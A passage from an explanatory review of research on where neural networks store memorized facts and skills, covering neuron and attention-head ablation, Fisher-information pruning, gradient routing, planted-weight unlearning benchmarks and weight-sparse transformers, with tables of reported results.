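2. **Rewinding.** They replaced one layer's final weights with those from an earlier stage of training. The network learned most of the wrong labels late, yet rewinding the last layers to a stage before that hardly reduced its accuracy on them.
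3. **Retraining.** They reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled pictures only, with every other layer frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the memorized wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those pictures.

The third test is the most convincing, because the memorized labels must have come from the frozen layers. It can show that a layer is unnecessary but not that one is needed, since a failed retraining may have reached a different solution. When one layer of a digit-recognition network was retrained, accuracy on the wrong labels passed 70% and then ended below 10%.

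Maini and colleagues then searched by neuron, treating each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. They zeroed the neuron that mattered most for one picture and least for the others, and repeated this until the network's answer for that picture changed. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 neurons for wrongly labelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The zeroed neurons were scattered over several layers, and their distribution across layers was similar for both groups.

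They take this to mean that a few neurons hold each memory. But a memorized label may just be easier to overturn. The cat photograph still contains everything that normally makes the network answer "cat", so a small disturbance may stop it from answering "truck". A correctly labelled cat has no such rival answer. Removing five neurons could therefore break a memory that is spread over many more.

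In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues controlled the storage site themselves. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons in each layer active for every picture and assigns each picture a few others that are active in training only when that picture appears. After training, the researchers switched off all the picture-specific neurons:

| Collection | Wrongly labelled pictures, before and after | Correctly labelled pictures, before and after | New pictures, before and after |
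|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Some of the pictures that the CIFAR-10 network lost had kept their original labels. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled, so the network had probably memorized them too. The experiment shows that training can confine memories to chosen neurons, though nothing in ordinary training favours this.

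### Removing directions from a layer

A memory can also be a pattern across a whole layer's weights, which no removal of single neurons would isolate. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, looked for such patterns with the Fisher information matrix F. It measures how much the network's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. For a small change δ, the difference between the old and new probabilities (their KL divergence) is approximately:

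½ δᵀFδ

The matrix is an average over examples. If a direction in the weights affects every one of 50,000 pictures equally, it keeps its full strength in the average. A direction that affects only one picture shrinks by a factor of 50,000. Shared features should therefore lie along the directions to which the output is most sensitive, and memories of single pictures along the others. The researchers kept only the top k directions u₁, …, u_k of a layer with weights w:

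w_new = Σⱼ≤k (uⱼ · w) uⱼ

An image network was trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, until it classified everything correctly. When only about 45 directions in the first layer were kept, accuracy on ordinary pictures was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30% (guessing would give 10%). In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more directions were kept, so no number of directions preserved accuracy on the ordinary pictures while losing it on the noise.

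This result doesn't show that the memories are in the first layer, because the later layers may recognize each noise image from details that the reduced first layer no longer passes on. The last layer may also store memories that this method can't separate from everything else there.

The result also depends on which pictures go into the average. In a second experiment, 10% of the ordinary pictures had wrong labels. In the network's second-to-last convolutional layer, the method separated wrong labels from correct ones when Bernstein and colleagues computed F on correctly labelled pictures alone, but the separation was weaker when they included the wrongly labelled ones. In practice, people may not know in advance which examples a network has memorized.

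In small transformers trained on regression problems, applying the same operation to an MLP block reduced performance on memorized problems and improved it on new ones. Applying it to the adjacent attention layer reduced performance on both. The researchers distinguish the method from unlearning because it offers no way to choose which individual memory to remove.

### Copied images in image generators

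Studies disagree about whether image generators store memorized images in specific places. Some generators reproduce training images almost exactly when given the original caption. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) traced this copying to a few neurons, often just one, and prevented it by switching them off. *Finding Dori* (2025) argued in response that the memorization is not local. After researchers removed the weights thought to store an image, slightly changing the caption's numerical representation could bring the image back. Different removal methods also selected different weights for the same image.

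The two findings are compatible if the neurons connect a particular caption to an image that the generator can also produce in other ways. Switching off the neurons would then stop that caption from producing the image but leave the image in the weights. Someone testing whether a language model has forgotten Merkel's mother tongue should likewise search for prompts that still produce "German", instead of only repeating the prompt used to find the components.

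### Attention heads behind a skill

Removal can also locate skills, such as arithmetic, that involve more than recalling one fact. Removing Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations, and finding the best five step by step takes 5,120. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed as few as 100. They removed a different random group of heads in each evaluation and fitted a linear model:

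accuracy = β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ + error

Here Φᵢⱼ is 1 if evaluation i removed head j and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the estimated effect of removing that head. There are more unknowns than evaluations, so many solutions fit equally well. The method therefore adds a penalty on the total size of the effects, which sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few heads matter and the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

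Removing groups also helps detect redundant heads. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a task, and each evaluation removes each head with a probability of 10%. Removing one head at a time shows no effect for either. With random groups, removing one head matters whenever the other is also missing, so with enough data (and without the penalty) each would get an effect of −0.1 on a scale where complete failure is −1.

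When Bair and colleagues removed the five highest-ranked heads, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 40.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 60.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while average accuracy on four general tests fell by about one point in each. Removing heads selected on the maths problems also lowered Llama's accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Accuracy at writing code fell by between 6.9 and 49.0 points across the six models.

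Most of the maths effect in Llama came from two heads, which together accounted for a drop of about 35 points. An earlier study identified the same two as attending to the first and second number in a calculation. This agreement is better evidence than the ranking alone, because repeated searches gave considerably different results. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average half of the top two heads identified by removing heads one at a time, and a third of the top five.

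The heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient. In preliminary tests, a model performed poorly when it kept these heads but lost most of the others. Bair and colleagues also first filtered out "universal" heads, whose removal damaged many tasks, so the remaining heads look more specific to the skill than the raw search results. Removing one universal head in Llama's second layer lowered maths accuracy by 81.3 points and general accuracy by 37.9.

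In two smaller Llama models, removing a single attention head lowered scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests to the level of guessing but had little effect on other general tests. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head handles the format of the questions more than any particular subject. A researcher who had tested only multiple-choice questions about biology might have concluded that the head was specific to biology.

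### Neurons for a language

A "German neuron" could be a neuron for writing German or one that helps the model recall that Merkel speaks German. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for the first kind. They measured how often each neuron was active on text in different languages and selected those active mainly in one or a few languages. Switching off a language's neurons made the model markedly worse at that language.

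Mondal and colleagues found in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) that changing the activations of such neurons, or fine-tuning them, did not reliably improve performance on tasks in a model's weaker languages. The neurons can still be necessary for producing a language, but they do not seem to contain the whole ability to use it. Removing the neurons for German text would also be a poor test of the Merkel fact, because the prompt and the answer "German" are both in English.

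### Components that move during training

Developers often locate a skill in order to train only those components and leave the rest alone. This assumes that the skill will stay where it is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, posted in May 2026, tested the assumption by mapping circuits repeatedly while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the causal effect of every connection:

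distance = Σ |effect before training − effect after training|

Circuits changed substantially, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. Some of that difference may be measurement error, since attention circuits also varied more between random samples of the same data. Mapping an unchanged model on two random samples would show how much of the measured change comes from sampling alone.

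The researchers then fine-tuned only 800 located components (individual weight matrices) and compared the result with fine-tuning 800 random ones, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Limiting the number of components seems to have helped, whichever ones they trained. Wang and Veitch had also found that editing random attention heads could work as well as editing selected ones.

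Locating components helped slightly more when the task was to remove biological knowledge. Training the located components gave a forgetting score of 73.6% and left the model with 45.7% accuracy on a separate test, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% for random components. Chen and colleagues attribute this to knowledge tasks relying more on MLP blocks, which are more stable. For continuing a repeated pattern, a skill that depends mainly on attention, the forgetting scores were 95.5% for located components and 95.2% for random ones.

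In a further test on arithmetic, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, mapped its circuit, then went back to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This clearly beat the other choices. However, identifying those components requires a complete round of training, so they propose predicting the later circuit from the gradients at the start.

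## Testing the methods on models with a known storage site

Suppose integrated gradients selects four neurons for the Merkel fact and a trained mask selects four different ones. We can't tell which method is right, because nobody knows where the model stores the fact. Even if both selected the same neurons, they could share a bias, for instance towards neurons that write "German" at the end of the prompt. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating one method's choice as the correct answer is circular, because it only measures how well other methods agree with that one.

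Researchers can choose the storage site before they train the model on the data. If they allow only certain weights to change while the model learns a new fact, the models before and after training differ only in those weights. They can then check how many of those weights a localization method finds.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They used models trained on older text, which could not have seen the sentences. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model and followed four steps:

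1. Choose 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random, across all layers.
2. Train only the value vectors of those neurons, until the model reproduces the sentence almost perfectly.
3. Use a localization method to select a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer.
4. Calculate the recall, which is the share of the planted neurons that the method selected.

The study compared five methods. One gives higher scores to neurons that are strongly active on the sentence, one uses integrated gradients, and one sets each neuron to zero in turn. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They train a mask over all the neurons together, keeping as few neurons as possible while the model still reproduces the sentence.

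All five methods did far better than random selection, and the two mask methods did best. When information was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and each method selected 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models, compared with about 0.5% expected from random selection.

However, recall doesn't count false alarms. In a model with 300,000 neurons, the researchers would plant the sentence in 300 of them and the method would select 1,500. At 80% recall, those 1,500 would include 240 of the planted neurons and 1,260 others. Deleting them all would mostly remove neurons where the sentence wasn't planted.

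The methods also had higher recall when Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons than in 1%. The researchers suggest that the information was more concentrated and so easier to find. If a model normally spreads a fact more thinly than in these tests, the same methods may find less of it.

### Sentences the model memorized by itself

To see whether the results carry over to ordinary training, Chang and colleagues collected passages that the models could already recite, including poems, Bible verses, computer code and postal addresses. The true site is unknown here, so they removed the selected neurons and measured how many words of the passage the model still predicted correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed 0.5% of the neurons:

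| Method | GPT-2 XL: the passage | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia-6.9B: the passage | Pythia-6.9B: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| One neuron at a time | −46.1 | −4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
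| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The methods ranked in broadly the same order as in the planting test, which is good evidence that the planting test measures something useful. Scoring neurons one at a time did not give the best set, probably because it misses interactions between neurons that a mask can capture.

None of the methods isolated a single passage. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from several of these sources, which could explain some of the sharing. The planting test can't distinguish these explanations because each copy of the model received only one new sentence. If a model stores many people's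 mother tongues in shared neurons, even a perfect method would select neurons for Merkel's mother tongue that also matter for Helmut Kohl's.

In another experiment, the researchers used integrated gradients scores to choose which neurons to remove from GPT-2 XL. They removed the same number either from one layer (4.7% of its neurons) or from 47 layers (0.1% of each). Spreading the removals over many layers erased more of the passage, except when compared with layer 1, where removals damaged every passage. They conclude that the model distributes each memory over many layers. However, part of the difference arises because removing 4.7% of a single layer includes many neurons with low scores.

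### Controlling what each example may change

Chang and colleagues trained a finished model on one sentence at a time. With gradient masking, researchers can choose the storage site during ordinary training on mixed text. Training normally changes every weight w in proportion to the gradient of the loss L. Gradient masking multiplies the change by a number m that depends on the example:

change in w = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

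Here η is the learning rate. Suppose two weights have gradients of 2 and −3, and η is 0.01. On ordinary text both masks are 1, so the weights change by −0.02 and 0.03. On a sentence about Merkel's mother tongue, the masks might be 1 and 0, so only the first weight would change, although the model would still use both weights to make its prediction.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply the mask to activations rather than to individual weights. A layer's output a becomes:

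m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop leaves the number unchanged but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction doesn't change. When m is 0, no gradient flows back through that entry to the weights that produced it.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They used digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to train only the last 16, and added a penalty that favours small values. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blurred picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is not automatic, because a network trained on only half of the digits can usually reconstruct the other half too.

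They also assigned a concept to one entry of the residual stream, which normally has no privileged basis. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they let the gradient pass through only one entry of the stream in layers 6 to 18 whenever the next word was "California". After training, the words whose output vectors pointed most strongly along that entry included "California", and also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. Adding a number to this entry made the model write about California.

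### Absorption and its cost

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data absorption. They propose that routing some examples to a region creates features there that also help with similar, unrouted examples. Because those features already reduce the error on the unrouted examples, the model is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. A developer who routed only half of the sentences about Merkel might therefore find that the region also stored what the model learned from the rest.

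Researchers tested routing on a model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to continue stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from those stories to these neurons during training, and deleted the neurons afterwards. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this worked better than training a new model without the labelled stories, because the new model still learned from the unlabelled ones. When all the forest stories were labelled, training without them was the most robust method. Routing also made the model somewhat worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

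In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those 640 neurons at first harmed the model on all the text tested. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts that the researchers wanted the model to forget, and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. To repair the model, they trained it on ordinary text for 32 steps. They then trained it briefly on two of the biology texts to see how much of what it had lost would return. After this, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The biology figure was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

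The technique can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a grid, but wanted it to reach only one. When a label showed which kind it had reached, they updated only the module assigned to that kind. With labels for 5% of squares, the agent using only the module for the wanted kind did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. They caution that the setting was very simple and that an agent will not always behave sensibly after losing a module.

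In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a variant that masks the gradients of the weights themselves. They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better trade-off than data filtering between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge.

### Personal data in a known set of weights

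Boglioni and colleagues used gradient masking to build a test for unlearning, which tries to remove chosen information from a trained model. They took 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, and divided them into six groups. Training on each group could change only a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They excluded the table of token vectors, the normalization layers and the last two layers from this division of the weights.

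They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Training on the ordinary text could change every weight. Finally, they taught the models to answer questions by training only the last two layers, where they had not planted anything. General test scores stayed close to those of the original models.

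The models memorized too little when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, and even at 5% they memorized fewer details than models that could use all their weights. Even 1% of the weights probably had enough capacity. In the smaller model, that is roughly ten million weights, which could hold about 20 million bits at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, or 100,000 bits for each of a group's 200 people. The facts may have been hard to learn using so few, scattered weights.

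For each type of detail, the researchers chose 100 people from three of the groups whose details the model should forget, and 100 from the other three whose details it should remember. The two sets always contained different types of detail, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to remember, because some methods could not separate the sets otherwise. This makes the task easier than forgetting Merkel's mother tongue while remembering Deneuve's, where both facts are of the same type.

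To measure precision, the researchers scored every weight by how much, or in which direction, the unlearning method had changed it, then calculated the AUROC for telling planted weights from others. For example, if two planted weights change by 5 and 2, and two others by 3 and 1, there are four ways to pair a planted weight with another weight. The planted weight changes more in three of them, so precision is 0.75. A method that ignores the planted site gets 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable one for each method.

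They tested three current methods. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME and MEMIT that rewrites the output matrices of selected MLP blocks. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the information to forget differs most from the information to keep. SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability and doesn't choose a site beforehand. For comparison, an "oracle" received the true list of planted weights and could change only those. The table shows the results for email addresses:

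| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1-billion-parameter model** | | | | |
| Answer tokens still correct, people to forget | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Answer tokens still correct, people to remember | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Change on a general knowledge test (points) | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| **7-billion-parameter model** | | | | |
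| Answer tokens still correct, people to forget | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Answer tokens still correct, people to remember | 69.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change on a general knowledge test (points) | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |

Across all four types of detail and both models, the existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516, and the oracle between 0.910 and 0.915. The oracle's high score is expected, since it was allowed to change only the planted weights. More importantly, SimNPO and MemFlex could suppress much of the information while changing planted and other weights almost equally.

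A model with two weights shows how that can happen. Its output is y = w₁ + w₂, and training planted a fact by raising w₁ from 0 to 1 while w₂ stayed at 0. Gradient descent is then used to bring y back to 0. Both weights have the same gradient, so both fall by 0.5, leaving w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The output is now 0, but half of the planted change remains in w₁, cancelled by the opposite change in w₂. If later training moves w₂ back towards 0, part of the fact returns.

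Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten details would return by training the unlearned models a little further on other people's details and then questioning them repeatedly. Many of the forgotten email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the oracle did, despite its low precision. In one case, the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Precise changes may therefore help forgetting last, but they don't seem to be the only way to achieve this.

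The comparison also gives the oracle an advantage that a real method would not have. By design, the model stores information about the people to forget and the people to remember in separate weights, so the oracle can erase one group without overwriting anything learned about the other. The oracle also uses a different training objective from the other methods. A useful control would apply the oracle's objective to a random set of weights of the same size. If that worked nearly as well, knowing the site would matter less than limiting how many weights could change.

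### When the best place to intervene is elsewhere

Earlier work had questioned whether unlearning has to target the site where the information is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran controlled experiments on methods that change only selected weights, and concluded that no single set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. Hase and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about tracing and editing facts.

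In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by changing either the model's own weights or a small LoRA addition, so they knew where each fact was stored. A localization score distinguished the two sites with an AUROC of 0.981. The researchers then tried to make the model forget each fact, once by changing its own weights and once by changing a LoRA addition, with the same objective, data and number of steps.

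Changing the LoRA addition gave the better result for 35 of 36 facts, measured by how much the model forgot minus the damage to its other abilities. The storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36.

One of the two options was much easier to use, wherever the fact was stored, so this result doesn't mean that the storage site was misleading. If half of the facts were in each place, a method that always works better through LoRA would match the storage site about half the time. The experiment shows that ease of use can outweigh correct knowledge of the site, but with only two options it can't show how often this happens.

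Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (size of unrelated changes + ε)

The best selection method depended strongly on the training objective. Only about 14% of the MLP neurons selected for either of two related objectives were selected for both. On Boglioni and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, one existing method ranked first of ten with one objective and eighth with the other. Ranking by estimated storage came sixth with both.

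On a separate set of facts, without the planted weights, choosing neurons at random worked better than seven of the nine other selection methods, including the ranking by storage. The new score did better than random choice, but by less than 0.01 on the researchers' scale. Its advantage elsewhere was also unstable. With a third objective, it did worse overall than several simpler methods, mostly because of its results on birth cities. In a narrower comparison, it barely led the strongest competing method, and it fell behind when the researchers repeated the runs.

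### A case for finding the lookup

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives the best evidence that localization can help. Guo, Syed and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to train when removing facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Some methods choose components by their effect on the final answer. The researchers instead chose the MLP blocks that appear to look up facts about the subject. This choice follows the account of recall in which those blocks add information at the subject's name and attention later extracts it.

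Training only the lookup components removed facts in a way that carried over better to other question formats and was less likely to be undone by further training. For Merkel, this would mean changing the blocks that add "German" at the end of her name, rather than the late neurons that raise the score of "German" before the model answers. Blocking a late neuron could leave the fact available for questions the model answers by another route, such as multiple-choice questions.

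This is compatible with the negative results, since differences between sites are more likely to appear when the researcher changes the question or retrains the model. A good site must also be one that the unlearning method can change effectively, and Qian and colleagues found that two unlearning methods may need different sites for the same fact.

The results on finding a site and on changing it also come from different kinds of method. Hard Concrete found most of the neurons in which Chang and colleagues had planted a sentence because it searched for the neurons the model needed to recite that sentence. AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO search for changes that alter the answer, so their poor precision doesn't show that a method designed to find the planted weights would also fail. Boglioni and colleagues did not test such a method.

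### How natural a planted site is

In an ordinary model, training on facts about different people can change the same weights, so the stored facts may overlap as they do in a linear associative memory. A planted model stores the facts about each group of people in weights reserved for that group. This makes it a good test of whether a method can find a storage site that exists, but it can't show that an ordinary model has one.

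The shape of the planted site also affects how precise a method appears. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the site at random over individual weights, and three groups together occupy 15% of the weights. A value vector with 4,096 weights would contain about 614 planted ones, and almost every other value vector in the same layers would contain nearly as many. A method that selects whole neurons therefore has little chance of finding neurons with many more planted weights than the rest, although some neurons may have learned more than others. Methods that change whole matrices have the same difficulty, so their precision is low partly because they work with larger units than the individual weights used in the test.

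The researchers also tried masks made of complete attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized about as much as they did with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights for the released models because such masks do not depend on a particular architecture. Models with whole-neuron masks would be a fairer test for methods that search by neuron, and comparing scores on both kinds of model would show how much the shape of the storage site affects the results.

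Planting does not seem to leave the weights looking very unusual. A classifier trained to recognize shifts in the weights after masked training scored 0.485, only slightly better than the 0.438 for guessing. A method is therefore unlikely to pass the test by spotting obvious traces of the mask. But this result doesn't show that the model uses the planted weights as it would use weights selected by training without a mask.

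### Models trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to change how the whole model is trained, so that researchers can follow its computations without choosing a site for each fact. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They forced most of the weights to stay at zero throughout training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They then removed as many components as they could while the model still performed a simple task, and examined what was left.

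One task was to finish a piece of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, two neurons in an early MLP block process the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark, and the other indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit is small enough to draw completely, and the model fails the task without it.

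Across the tasks tested, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the tradeoff between capability and circuit size, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take far more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability.

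A rule about quotation marks needs only a few connections because it works for every piece of code. No such rule predicts a person's mother tongue, so a model has to store a separate answer for each person whose language can't be guessed from their name. A sparse model could make it easier to trace how "German" gets from Merkel's name to the end of the prompt, but it would still need enough weights to store the answers for everyone else.
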